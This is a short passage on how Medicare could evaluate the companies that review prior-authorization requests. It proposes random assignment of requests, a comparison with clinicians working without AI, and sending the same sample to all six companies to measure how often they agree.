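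Medicare could learn much more by having two or more companies work in the same state and assigning each request to one of them at random. Patients of the stricter and more lenient companies would then differ only by chance, and researchers could compare their pain, later surgery and hospital stays. Medicare could also give some requests to clinicians working without AI to find out whether AI makes a difference. Sending the same sample of requests to all six companies would show within days how often they agree, though not which is right.
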